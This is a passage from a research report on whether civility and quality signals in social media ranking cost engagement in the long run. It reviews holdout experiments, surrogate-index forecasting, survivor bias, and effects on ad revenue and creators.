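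These findings cover many kinds of changes, though, and Sigerson and colleagues list content quality, along with aggressive charging in games and some pricing tests, as areas where reversals are more common. Netflix's comparison also stopped at two months, so it would have missed a reversal like the one in Facebook's notification test if it took most of a year.

It is hard to estimate how often early losses reverse, because platforms tend to end experiments early when the results look bad. A test of a quality signal that caused a large early loss would rarely run long enough to show whether the loss reversed or kept growing. The published examples are also fewer than they appear, because the two workshop papers share several organizers and the later one repeats Facebook's and YouTube's ranking tests from the earlier one.

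Recent publications add little evidence on how the engagement cost of societal goals changes over time. *KuaFu*'s ten-month holdout, described earlier, tested a better shopping recommender. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) uses a Netflix holdout to study the company's 2025 changes to personalization, which mainly aimed to raise engagement. *Experiment Registration for The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2025) describes a nine-year experiment involving Meta that concerns advertising, though it does show that a large platform can keep an experiment going for years.

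The closest recent result on quality comes from *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026), which used a two-month holdout to test filters that remove out-of-date items from a feed. Users with the filters dismissed 0.16% fewer items than the holdout group, and their positive engagement was 0.26% higher (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.44%). This supports the view that some quality signals need not reduce engagement after two months. However, a single comparison cannot show whether the gain was growing or shrinking, and removing out-of-date items is a less contentious goal than promoting civility.

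Platforms probably have private evidence about the long-term costs. Sigerson and colleagues count at least seven that have tested a single feature for three months or more.

### Losses that grow

Chronological feeds are the clearest example of a growing loss. Time spent was still falling when Facebook's ten-day test in 2018 ended.

Microsoft saw a slower decline when it deliberately made the results of its search engine, Bing, less relevant. Users at first worked harder at rewording their searches to finish the same task, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Anyone who counted searches in a short test could therefore have mistaken frustration for engagement.

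Pandora, a music service, also found delayed effects when it varied the number of ads listeners heard. The effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. In these three cases, the platform made its service less relevant or more irritating, and users took time to respond fully.

Gains can grow in the same way. YouTube tested more varied recommendations on its home page for over four months. The number of people who watched at least one video a day rose, and the effect grew over time. Gains can also fade, as at Pinterest, where a feature using badges raised daily active users by 7% soon after the test began but by only 2.5% later.

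These examples suggest that a societal signal's long-run effect on engagement depends on whether users find the feed better. Clickbait penalties may improve retention because people dislike being misled. A signal that reduces polarization may not have this advantage. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the rankers Add News and Challenging Stereotypes made users' experience slightly worse. If satisfaction determines retention, those two rankers could reduce the time users spend by more over a year than they did in the experiment, even if they continued to reduce polarization.

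### Why effects take time

Trust in a recommender builds up over many recommendations. *Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits* (2023) explains this with research on Google's ads. A misleading ad may win a click now but make the user less likely to click on later ads, and a good ad can make later clicks more likely. Posts and videos may have similar effects.

Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, give a simple model of the process. A recommender can show "chocolate", which is immediately appealing but lowers satisfaction, or "kale", which is less appealing but raises it. The model keeps a running score, p. After each recommendation, p shrinks to 90% of its value, then rises by 1 for kale or falls by 1 for chocolate. Satisfaction s lies between 0 and 1:

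s = 1/(1 + e^(−0.25p))

Average engagement is 8s for a chocolate item and 2s for a kale item. These numbers come from one of the researchers' simulations. Applying them to a feed that switches from only chocolate to only kale gives:

| Stage | Satisfaction | Engagement with the next item |
|---|---|---|
| Long run with only chocolate | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Immediately after the switch | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| After 4 kale items | 0.31 | 0.63 |
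| After 10 kale items | 0.68 | 1.36 |
| Long run with only kale | 0.92 | 1.85 |

Engagement falls by three-quarters at first but eventually reaches three times its original level. Repeating one chocolate item and two kale items produces even more engagement than showing only kale, averaging about 2.9. Once users are satisfied, an occasional chocolate item adds more engagement through its immediate appeal than it removes by lowering satisfaction.

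A quality signal therefore raises long-run engagement in this model only while the feed contains too much chocolate. A platform that has already demoted most of its clickbait might permanently lose engagement by demoting more. The early results from Facebook and YouTube do not show how much clickbait a platform can demote before that happens.

Habits delay users' responses to both good and bad changes. People may keep opening an app out of habit after its feed gets worse, and people who have stopped opening it will not see that it has improved. When an app sends fewer notifications, users may have to replace a habit of responding to them with one of opening the app unprompted. Some of the lost visits may return quickly, because a notification can bring forward a visit that the user would have made later that day.

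Novelty can inflate early engagement, but a redesigned feed can lower it until people learn how it works. Sigerson and colleagues found wide agreement that such effects are common but disagreement about whether they often change decisions. One platform ignores the first few days of data.

The supply of good items can run out too. If a ranker promotes bridging posts, the best ones may hold people's attention for a few weeks before the feed becomes repetitive. A large platform could encourage people to write more of them, but outside researchers running an experiment can only use the posts already available.

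Recommenders also learn from the behavior they influence. If a platform demotes clickbait for 1% of users, a shared prediction model still learns mostly from the other 99%. After a full launch, it would learn from people who see less clickbait, so its predictions might change. The loss of engagement could shrink as the model finds good posts that people enjoy. Or the model could find posts that attract the same quick clicks without triggering the clickbait penalty, which would undo some of the improvement in quality.

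Finally, dissatisfied users can leave, which can raise the average time per user while total time falls. Suppose 900 satisfied users spend 30 minutes a day on a platform and 100 dissatisfied users spend 10. The average is 28 minutes. If all the dissatisfied users leave, the average among those who remain rises to 30, but total time falls from 28,000 minutes to 27,000. To detect this loss in an experiment, researchers have to count the users who left as spending zero minutes.

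Short tests have the opposite problem, because they mostly measure the reactions of frequent users. Someone who opens the app once a month may never enter a week-long test. If a cleaner feed mainly brings back occasional users, the test will miss much of the gain.

None of the published platform results separates these mechanisms. They show that delayed effects are possible, but a platform cannot use them to predict which changes will reverse or how long that will take.

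### Do users adjust within three months?

Stray and colleagues suggest that their experiment probably measured equilibrium effects, meaning that users had finished adjusting to the new rankers. They write that industry experience suggests users take "three months or so" to adjust, and cite Mladenov and colleagues.

That paper's own results are mathematical proofs and simulations. Each step in its model is one recommendation, not a day or a month, so the paper does not establish a three-month limit. It cites earlier Google and YouTube experiments as evidence that users change "over a period of months". It also says that a recommender's influence on users can extend over 10,000 to 100,000 steps, or about three months to nearly three years for someone who sees 100 recommendations a day.

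The workshop provides better support. Participants said that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily active users has a half-life of about one month, meaning that it takes about a month to reach half its long-run size. The table below shows how the effect develops if the remaining gap to its long-run size keeps halving at that rate, with a slower response in the last column for comparison.

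| Time since the change | Share of long-run effect, half-life of 1 month | Share of long-run effect, half-life of 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 27% | 10% |
| 1 month | 50% | 21% |
| 3 months | 88% | 50% |
| 5 months | 97% | 69% |
| 12 months | Nearly 100% | 94% |

If the half-life is one month, three months would be long enough to see most of the effect. But the one-month figure is a rule of thumb from the workshop, not a published estimate with a margin of error. Some responses are slower. For Pandora's effects to double between two months and a year on the same kind of curve, the half-life would have to be at least two months.

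A single curve of this kind cannot reverse, because it only moves toward its final value. A reversal requires a quick effect and a slower one in the opposite direction, such as an immediate loss of clicks followed by a gradual gain in trust. An effect that looks stable at three months could still change if the slower response has barely begun.

The experiment by Stray and colleagues was also shorter than "six months" suggests. The two Perspective rankers ran for almost five months before the team began removing the extension in February 2025. The three other rankers ran for about four months on X and Reddit and three and a half on Facebook.

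The published effects on time spent are averages over the whole treatment period, including the first few weeks. If the effect built up from zero with a half-life of one month, its average over five months would be about 72% of its final size. The reported loss of 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook would then mean a long-run loss of about 0.51 minutes a day. This is only an illustration, since the real effect could have appeared immediately or changed direction.

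People removing the extension may also have distorted the average. By 10 January, 44% of participants had removed it, yet the analysis includes about 174 days per person, more than the extension could have recorded with so many people leaving. The researchers may have counted days after removal as zero use. If so, the measured effect would shrink as people left, even if it stayed the same among those who remained.

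Stray and colleagues could test their equilibrium claim by publishing the effect for each month, using only people who still had the extension. Similar effects in the final months would support the claim, while a continuing rise or fall would count against it. Large margins of error could make these patterns hard to tell apart, and the election and inauguration might have changed how people reacted to political posts.

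Even if the effect on computers were stable, the long-run effect on a whole platform would be uncertain. Participants still saw the normal feed on their phones, so their trust in the platform and their habit of visiting it depended partly on posts that the experiment didn't change. Trust and habit respond slowly, and they could respond more strongly if a platform used the new ranker everywhere. The experiment therefore provides evidence about the average effect on computer use over the first few months, but it does not show that the effect would stay the same for years.

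## Can a short test forecast the long-run effect?

Short tests can forecast the long-run effects of routine changes fairly well, but they are less reliable for changes such as adding a civility signal. Most forecasting methods assume that a change affects retention only through metrics the platform has already measured, such as clicks and watch time. A civility signal may also make people trust or enjoy the platform more, which those metrics can miss.

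### Measuring what users have learned

One method avoids forecasting and looks for changes in the users themselves. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how Google used it to study whether people learn to ignore search ads. It has three stages:

1. Both groups use the same system for a while, to confirm that they behave alike.
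2. For several months, one group gets the new system and the other keeps the old one.
3. Both groups get the same system again. Any difference that remains must come from what people learned during the second stage.

The last stage is called the post-period. Without it, researchers would have to separate slow learning from the new system's immediate effect, which also changes with the seasons and with other updates. Hohnhold and colleagues found this basically impossible to do with statistical modeling, because the learned effects were so much smaller than the immediate ones.

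Here is an invented example for a civility ranker, in minutes per day:

| | New-ranker group | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First days, on different rankers | 29.4 | 30.0 | −0.6 |
| Three months later, both on the old ranker | 30.9 | 30.0 | +0.9 |

The new feed holds people's attention slightly less, but using it for three months has made them more willing to visit. If the immediate loss stays at 0.6 minutes, the long-run effect is a gain of about 0.3 minutes.

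The post-period gives no results until the new system has been running for months. Google solved this by running a second experiment, which gave the new system to a different random set of users each day. Those users had almost always seen the old system before, so comparing them with the long-term group shows how much the long-term group has learned so far.

Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads this way. In all ten, people's willingness to click moved toward a new level along a curve that flattened at about the same rate. According to *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), whether it rose or fell depended on ad quality, meaning the relevance of the ads people had already seen or clicked and the quality of the pages those ads linked to.

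Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years and reported that the change benefited both users and the business. A short test could have supported the opposite decision, since showing more ads brings in more money at first.

The method is harder to apply to a social media feed. A personalized ranker learns from each user's behavior, so two people on the same ranker see different posts if they clicked on different things over the previous three months. The post-period difference would then combine what users learned with what the ranker learned about them. Users may also start to lose their new habits as soon as the old feed returns.

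### The surrogate index

A platform that cannot wait months needs a surrogate, a short-run measurement that predicts a long-run outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several surrogates into one forecast. Let S be the short-run measurements, such as two weeks of clicks and watch time, and let Y be the long-run outcome, such as whether someone still uses the platform after a year.

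1. Using past data that include both, fit a model that predicts Y from S.
2. Run a short experiment and record S for every user in both groups.
3. Use the model to predict Y for each user.
4. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's.

In the simplest version, the forecast is the effect on each short-run measurement times its weight in the model, added together.

The forecast is correct only if the experiment assigns users fairly and two further conditions hold. The first, surrogacy, requires that the treatment affect Y only through S. Once we know a user's S, knowing which ranker they had must not improve our prediction of Y:

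average Y given S and the ranker = average Y given S

The other condition, comparability, requires S to predict Y in the experiment just as it did in the past data.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training program for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. Over nine years, the program raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The effect over the first six quarters was 11.7 points, so projecting it forward would have nearly doubled the true figure. A surrogate index built from the same six quarters, using the relationship between early and later outcomes at three other sites, gave an estimate of 6.1 points, but with only one quarter of data the estimate was 1.1 points.

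### How a forecast can get the sign wrong

Suppose past data show that a 1% fall in watch time goes with 0.2% lower retention. A platform tests a civility signal, and watch time falls by 0.5%. But users are also more satisfied, which raises retention by 0.3% without affecting watch time.

| | Effect on retention |
|---|---|
| Forecast from watch time (0.2 × −0.5%) | −0.1% |
| Direct effect of satisfaction, missing from the forecast | +0.3% |
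| True effect | +0.2% |

A short test can lead a platform to reject a change that would have kept more users. It can also lead the platform to accept a change that loses users. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a case of this second mistake, known to statisticians as the surrogate paradox, in which short-term engagement rises while long-term retention falls.

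A formula from Athey and colleagues shows why small changes to a feed are especially vulnerable. If the direct effect is the same for everyone, the forecast misses this much of it:

missed effect = direct effect × average of [ρ(1 − ρ) ÷ p(1 − p)]

Here p is the share of users on the new ranker, and ρ is the chance that a user with a given S is one of them. When a change moves watch time by only 0.5%, it is almost impossible to tell from a user's watch time which ranker they had. So ρ is close to p for everyone, the fraction is close to 1, and the forecast misses nearly the whole direct effect.

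Adding short-term measures improves the forecast if they capture effects on the long-run outcome that the existing measures miss. Athey and colleagues give the example of a platform that uses data from informative ads to predict purchases from clicks. For clickbait ads, this method would predict too many purchases, because the ads raise clicks without making anyone want the product. Adding time spent on the seller's website would reduce the error, because people who were misled leave quickly. For a civility signal, the natural addition is a survey, which could include the question about returning for similar posts.

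But surveys are noisy. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, treat every short-run metric as an imperfect measure of something unseen, such as satisfaction. With k equally good metrics whose errors are independent, the forecast captures this share of the true effect:

share captured = k × signal ÷ (k × signal + noise)

If the signal and noise variances are equal, one metric captures half of the effect, four capture 80% and nine capture 90%. If each metric has a correlation of only 0.2 with satisfaction, one captures 4%, and it takes 24 to capture half. Real feed metrics would probably do worse, since clicks, likes and watch time share many of the same errors. Adding a metric that does not reflect satisfaction does not help.

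A permanent new ranker makes the surrogacy condition harder to satisfy, even if the platform measures satisfaction perfectly. Users keep seeing the new feed after the two-week test ends, so it keeps affecting them in ways the test could not have recorded. Sigerson and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem in the field.

The weights in the model can also be wrong. People with more free time watch more videos and are more likely to return next month, so estimates from past data overstate how much retention depends on watch time. If the true figure in the example were 0.05% instead of 0.2%, the loss through watch time would be 0.025%, a quarter of the forecast. For a civility signal that reduces watch time, this error makes the predicted long-run loss too large.

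### How well have forecasts done?

The largest public test comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 1,098 versions of its personalization algorithms. They forecast average results over 63 days using only the outcome's own values from 14 days of data. The 95% agreement mentioned in the previous section comes from this study.

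That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most changes had no significant effect. About 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so always predicting no significant effect would have been right about 79% of the time. The published numbers also conflict. About 86.5% of the forecasts were not significant, compared with 79% of the 63-day results, so at least 7.5% of the forecasts must have disagreed with the results, and agreement cannot have exceeded 92.5%.

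The results for successful changes are more useful. Of the changes that a platform would have launched based on the forecast, 79% were significant improvements after 63 days. The platform would have launched 65% of all such improvements and no changes that proved significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues argue that missing a third of the successes is acceptable because a platform can run up to four times as many two-week tests as two-month ones.

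This is good evidence about routine changes at Netflix, but weaker evidence about societal signals, since those changes were meant to improve personalization. The first 14 days also make up 22% of the 63-day average, so part of the outcome was already known when the forecast was made.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to estimate effects on 18 months of revenue. After the first month, the estimates were indistinguishable from the actual effects. Choosing whom to target by early revenue alone did not detectably improve on existing practice.

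A more recent study of 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. If surrogacy and comparability both held and the relationships were linear, early treatment effects should predict later ones in the same way that early outcomes predict later outcomes. They did not, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00002).

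Such failures can also go unnoticed. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) used data from an email marketing experiment with 64,000 customers to test how well early signals forecast purchases. The surrogate index was off by 25%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7% of the time. A diagnostic check raised a warning in 11% of trials. In a similar test with 14 million users, the check detected the problem, but the larger sample did not correct the forecast.

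When some users' long-run outcomes are already known, Chen recommends using them to correct the forecasts for everyone else. For example, if people join a test of 90-day retention gradually, the earliest to join reach day 90 before the others. The correction works if early joiners resemble later ones. It cannot help a platform that wants to forecast outcomes two years ahead when no user's two-year outcome is known yet.

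### Learning from past experiments

Many platforms can use their large stock of old experiments to measure how retention responds to changes they made. Because each experiment assigned users at random, differences in users' free time do not distort the relationship. *Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Inference with Many Weak Instruments* (2025) develops one method for doing this.

Netflix has used this approach. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that the company built a new short-run metric from past experiments, then found on 123 old tests that launching changes by that metric would have produced better long-run results than launching them by its previous one. Netflix has since computed the new metric for 257 tests.

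Hartog and colleagues go a step further and forecast the long-run effect directly from similar experiments:

1. Take the new test's daily effects from day 6 to day 19.
2. Find the past tests whose early effects followed the most similar pattern.
3. Among those tests, estimate how early effects relate to the effect on day 55.
4. Apply that relationship to the new test.

This method does not assume that the whole long-run effect works through S. It could predict that a short-run effect would later reverse, if the effects of similar changes had reversed before. On DoorDash's data it was more accurate than two simplified versions of the surrogate approach. Hartog and colleagues could not compare it with the full surrogate index, which needs data on individual users.

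Old experiments can also mislead because chance differences between groups affect both early and late results. Suppose a new ranker has no effect, but its group happens to contain more heavy users. The group will show higher watch time in the first week and higher retention six months later. Across hundreds of tests with tiny true effects, such chance differences can make watch time look like an excellent predictor of retention. Sigerson and colleagues note that the same pattern appears even after researchers shuffle the group labels at random. One remedy, a form of the experiment splitting described earlier, is to measure the early effect in half of each test's users and the late effect in the other half.

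A metric can also stop being a good predictor once teams target it. One workshop participant described a company that finds activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification every seven days, day-7 activity will rise, but it will no longer predict day-60 activity as it did before.

The main obstacle for societal signals is a shortage of relevant experiments. Workshop participants agreed that a surrogate works well only for the kind of change it was learned from, so a platform would need a collection of long-running tests of civility or quality signals. The most important tests, those with large early losses, would mostly be missing from that collection.

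This may be why many platforms simply use the short-run effect on the metric they care about as their forecast, sometimes multiplying it by a fixed factor. Sigerson and colleagues report that more elaborate methods often fail to beat this. But a short-run loss multiplied by a positive number is still a loss, so this method would have missed the later gain from YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos.

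### Why the best weights are hard to find

Platforms can't skip these forecasts and set the value model's weights to maximize retention, as they would like to, because there are too many combinations to test. Trying three values for each of ten weights would take 59,049 versions of the ranker, and real value models have far more weights.

The differences are also very small. The week-long Kuaishou test described earlier used about 20 million users and measured seven-day retention to within about 0.04%. Reliably telling apart two settings whose effects differ by 0.02% would take about eight times as many users. Near the best setting, retention hardly changes when a weight changes, for the same reason that the first small weight on quality loses almost no engagement. The exact optimum is therefore very hard to find, but a platform loses little by missing it slightly.

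Platform staff have rules of thumb in place of exact estimates. At a workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up, staff said that actions requiring more time, effort or intent tend to matter more for retention. A long comment is a better sign than a short one, and following an account or bookmarking a post is especially good. These rules favor considered choices over quick reactions, though an angry argument can also produce long comments.

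### When the change affects who is left to measure

A long test can mislead if it measures only the people who stayed. In this invented example, each group starts with 1,000 users, and the platform surveys those still active after a year:

| | Old ranker | Civility ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Users still active | 800 | 900 |
| Average satisfaction, out of 10 | 7.0 | 6.7 |

The civility ranker's average satisfaction may be lower only because it kept more people. Suppose that 800 of its users are just as satisfied as those on the old ranker, and the other 100 are lukewarm people who rate the platform at 4 and would otherwise have left. Those 100 people lower the average, even though the new ranker made nobody less satisfied. This is survivor bias, which also made the average rise in the earlier example of dissatisfied users leaving.

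A larger sample doesn't help, because the users who stay under the old ranker are different kinds of people from those who stay under the new one. Chen recommends an outcome that can be measured for everyone who entered the experiment, such as whether they are still active. That share is 80% for the old ranker and 90% for the new one.

If the platform needs to know about satisfaction itself, it can calculate a range for the effect on people who would have stayed anyway. The civility ranker kept 100 extra people, but the platform does not know which ones. Removing the 100 lowest ratings gives the most favorable comparison, and removing the 100 highest gives the least favorable. If the lowest 100 average 4 and the highest 100 average 10, the effect lies between −0.75 and 0. This assumes that the civility ranker drove nobody away.

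The Google studies had a version of this problem because they tracked browser cookies, which people can delete. If the new system changed whose cookies lasted, the post-period would compare different kinds of people. Hohnhold and colleagues consider this unlikely because ad quality predicted the learned effects, and there is no obvious reason it would also predict which cookies survive.

### Should long holdouts be mandatory?

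In 2025 the Knight-Georgetown Institute proposed requiring platforms to run long-term holdouts. The case for this is strong, because platforms need some long experiments to check the forecasts from every method above, and even a few can show whether a surrogate is reliable. Sigerson and colleagues, two of whom work at the Institute, conclude that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment."

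Large platforms already run such groups for their own purposes. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that the nine-year advertising experiment mentioned earlier was possible because the researchers "stumbled upon" a holdout group in Facebook's testing system.

However, engineers have to keep an old version of the product working, and the users on it miss improvements. With a societal signal, that could mean leaving some people exposed to more harassment for a year or longer to measure the benefit of reducing it.

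The burden would also fall unevenly. Suppose a rule required every platform to hold out 1% of its users. By the formula given earlier, a platform with a billion users and good baseline data could detect a change in time spent as small as about 0.1%. With 10 million users, the same platform could detect only changes of about 1% or more, so it would bear the engineering cost but usually learn little about a single signal.

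A rule mandating experiments would need to require a separate holdout for each signal, because a single holdout from all of a company's changes cannot isolate the effect of a civility term. Companies would also have to publish results for the people who left as well as those who stayed. Otherwise, the experiments could have the same survivor bias that makes many long-run comparisons hard to trust.

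## What happens to revenue, creators and rivals when a whole platform changes?

Most experiments so far have measured minutes or clicks among a small share of users. A company deciding whether to launch a societal signal for everyone needs to know how much money it would lose once advertisers, creators and rival platforms react. Those reactions could make the actual loss much larger or smaller than the measured one, and researchers have measured few of them.

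### From minutes to money

As described earlier, for a platform funded by ads:

revenue = users × minutes per user × ads per minute × price per ad

Meta gets about 98% of its revenue from ads. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue for the four quarters ending then was $241.6 billion, based on that report, its 2025 results and its reports for the first two quarters of 2026. If people spent 1% less time on all of Meta's apps and nothing else changed, the company would lose about $2.4 billion a year. A 0.1% drop would cost it about $240 million a year, which helps explain why platforms care about such small changes.

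Profit would fall by a larger percentage than revenue, because Meta's costs would hardly change if people scrolled a little less. In the third quarter of 2026, 1% of ad revenue was about $630 million, or 5% of operating profit.

Outsiders would struggle to see such a loss in the accounts. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) reports that Meta showed 10% more ads in that quarter than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each. At 10% a year, the number of ads grows by 1% in under six weeks.

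The assumption that nothing else changed is also a strong one. When a browser extension hid toxic posts on Facebook, for example, people saw 27% fewer ads but spent only 9% less time there, so ads per minute fell by about a fifth.

### Can a platform make up the loss with more ads?

The best evidence on ads per minute comes from the music service Pandora. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on almost 35 million listeners that ran for 21 months from June 2014. Nine groups got three, four or six ad breaks an hour, with an average of one, one and a half or two ads per break. Pandora did not always have a suitable ad to play, so the groups actually heard between 2.7 and 5.0 ads an hour.

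Each extra ad per hour on Pandora reduced listening in the final month by 2.1% (95% confidence interval 1.9% to 2.3%). Only about 18% of the loss came from shorter listening on the days people used the service. The rest came from people listening on fewer days or not at all, so measuring only minutes per visit would have missed most of the loss.

Listeners also responded slowly to the extra ads. In the first month or two, 1% more ads reduced listening by about 0.02%, and the effect grew to about 0.07% before levelling off after 12 to 15 months. A later Pandora experiment with seven million users, described in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, also found that listening took more than a year to settle, while sales of ad-free subscriptions settled in under six months. More ads led more people to subscribe, so a six-month test would have captured most of the gain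 in subscriptions but not the full loss of listening.

Even the long-run effect is small. If a social media feed behaved like Pandora, a platform that lost 1% of its users' time could keep its total number of ads unchanged by showing about 1.1% more ads per minute.

Showing as many ads may not bring in as much money, though. Pandora's usual schedule filled about 69% of the available ad slots, while the heaviest schedule filled only 62%. On a platform that auctions its slots, extra slots would probably lower the price instead of going unfilled. If a platform already shows the number of ads that earns it the most, a small increase gains almost nothing, for the same reason that a small first weight on quality loses almost no engagement. The platform would then have to accept most of the loss.

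Pandora is also an imperfect guide to feeds. People can listen to music while doing something else, and Pandora's listeners heard fewer than four ads an hour on the usual schedule, whereas ads make up about an eighth of what people see on Facebook.

### Do advertisers pay more for a cleaner feed?

A platform could also recover lost revenue by charging more per ad, if advertisers dislike appearing beside hostile posts. The price per ad would have to rise by 37% to make up for the 27% fall in ads on Facebook, but only by about 1% to make up for a 1% fall.

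Nobody seems to know whether prices would rise at all. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues write that causal evidence on how advertisers respond to toxicity is lacking. They suspect the response is small, partly because another study found advertisers unaware of misinformation near their ads. Their other evidence is the price of a thousand ad views on Twitter after Elon Musk bought it in late 2022 and many advertisers said they were worried about their brands:

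| Year | Price per thousand ad views |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $1.75 |
| 2023 | $0.68 |
| 2024 | $2.23 |

A 61% drop in ad prices would be a serious loss for any platform that sold the same number of ads, though Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues call the 2023 fall historically small and point out that prices recovered. Musk changed much more about the company than its moderation, so we can't tell from the prices what caused the fall or the recovery. We also can't tell how much X earned without knowing how many ads it sold.

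Such evidence can be misleading. In Pandora's experiment, more ads increased subscriptions, but when Goli and colleagues ignored the random assignment and compared listeners who happened to hear more or fewer ads, more ads appeared to reduce subscriptions.

A launch test would not reliably show how a full launch would affect revenue. Advertisers judge a platform as a whole, so if cleaner feeds for 1% of users raised ad prices at all, they would raise them for both the test and control groups, and comparing the groups would miss the increase. A test can also exaggerate the loss of revenue. If an advertiser has a fixed budget and the test group sees fewer ads, some of the unspent money will go to ads for the control group. After a full launch there would be no control group, so advertisers would have to compete for fewer slots or spend less.

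A direct answer would require a platform to randomly vary the posts around ads, tell advertisers about the difference and see what they bid.

### Why a test on single users misstates a full launch

Suppose a columnist has 10,000 readers on a platform, and a new ranker halves the reach of angry columns. In a test on 1% of users, about 100 of those readers get the new ranker and about 50 miss the column. The columnist loses 0.5% of the audience and will not notice. After a full launch, the columnist loses 50% and has a strong reason to write differently or leave.

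Reactions like this can bias the measured cost in either direction:

| Reaction to a full launch | Effect on the cost measured in a test |
|---|---|
| Creators make more of the posts that the ranker now promotes | Too high |
| Creators stop making hostile posts that held people's attention | Too low |
| People get fewer replies and post less, so their friends have less to read | Too low |
| Advertisers pay more for cleaner surroundings | Too high |
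| Users who dislike the new feed leave, and their friends follow | Too low |
| Rival platforms make the same change | Too high |

**Creators.** Tests that assign users individually can miss effects on creators. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) describes a Facebook feature that led people who watched others' "stories" to send about 10% more text replies and 24% fewer emoji. A test that assigned users individually found no effect on the people who posted the stories, because both the test and control groups were replying to them. Facebook then assigned whole clusters of connected users to the same version. The effects on viewers were almost the same, but those on story creators were larger.

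LinkedIn uses a similar method to measure how a new feed ranker affects creators. As Su and Yan (2026) explain in *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces*, the company groups viewers around the creator whose posts they see most, then gives most of each creator's audience the same ranker, old or new. Because audiences overlap, some of a creator's viewers get the other ranker. If 30% of every creator's audience gets the other ranker, and the effect on a creator is proportional to the share of viewers with the new one, the test measures only 70% − 30% = 40% of the true effect. If 10% gets the other ranker, it measures 80%.

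Reducing the overlap is hard. When LinkedIn dropped every account with more than 20% of its audience on the wrong side, it lost 85% of the accounts, and the overall share fell only from 30.0% to 28.7%. Su and Yan got the share below 10% by removing the worst accounts in stages and reassigning their viewers each time. They also exclude the accounts with the largest audiences, typically the top 0.1%. Those creators may have the most influence on what other creators post, so this method could miss an important part of the response.

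The publishers' complaints to Facebook suggest that creators respond to ranking. Stray and colleagues expect that a full launch of their rankers would reduce polarization more than their experiment did, partly because journalists and politicians would adapt. That is plausible, but the engagement cost remains uncertain because creators might learn to make civil posts that people enjoy, or dull posts that merely score well with the classifier.

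When one user's behavior affects another's, an A/B test usually understates the change, whether it is a gain or a loss. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (Min, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem at Kuaishou. If a new feature makes people share more videos, some of those videos reach the control group, whose activity also rises, and the gap between the groups shrinks. Similarly, if a civility signal leads people to comment less, their friends in the control group get fewer comments and may visit less often, so the test would understate the loss.

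Kuaishou also assigns each cluster of connected users to the same test group, which reduces this bias but makes the results noisier, because people in a cluster tend to behave alike. Min and colleagues recommend that the largest cluster contain no more than 0.1% to 1% of users. They use data from before the test to recover some of the lost precision, much as CUPED does.

Friends' reactions could instead reduce the engagement lost when a filter hides toxic posts. People who see less toxicity also write less of it, so the filter would have less to remove.

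Stray et al. and Beknazar-Yuzbashev et al. both assigned individual volunteers, most of whom presumably did not know one another, so neither experiment can show which of these reactions would be larger.

Users in a test can already switch to rival platforms, so the measured loss in engagement includes some time that moved to rivals. In the toxicity experiment, most of the lost time seemed to go to other sites. If those sites had also hidden toxic posts, people would have had less reason to move, and each site would probably have lost less.

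For a platform acting alone, a small test can instead underestimate how many users would leave. Someone in the test who dislikes the new feed may stay because their friends are still on the platform, but after a full launch the friends may leave too. The results from Stray and colleagues may also be too optimistic for a platform acting alone, because their rankers changed Facebook, X and Reddit together. Participants who disliked the new Facebook feed could not switch to an unchanged feed on X.

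### A simulation of a whole debate

Simulations can change the feed for everyone at once. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (October 2026), Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello simulated changes to the Italian debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022. They modelled how users retweeted "leaders", meaning politicians, parties and news outlets. After they kept only accounts that were active all year, each month had 75 to 90 leaders and 7,393 to 9,432 users.

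The model separates exposure, which is what people see, from engagement, which is what they do about it. For each user and leader:

expected retweets = posts seen × share of those posts from the leader × chance of retweeting each one

If a user sees 200 posts in a month, 10% of them from one newspaper, and retweets 5% of the newspaper's posts, the model predicts one retweet. A new ranker changes the share of posts that come from the newspaper, while a campaign that teaches people to recognize misinformation changes the share of those posts that the user retweets.

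Six adjustable numbers control these quantities, and the researchers fitted them to each month's data using the previous month's retweets. In the model, a leader gets more exposure by posting often and being popular with people whose past retweets resemble the user's.

The table shows the average effects when everyone gets the change. Diversity is the share of leaders among whom a user effectively spreads their retweets. Segregation measures how little the audiences of different groups of leaders overlap.

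| Change | Retweets per user per month | Diversity | Segregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos that teach people to spot manipulation | −1.6 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Prompts to think about accuracy | −0.3 | −0.0002 | Almost none |
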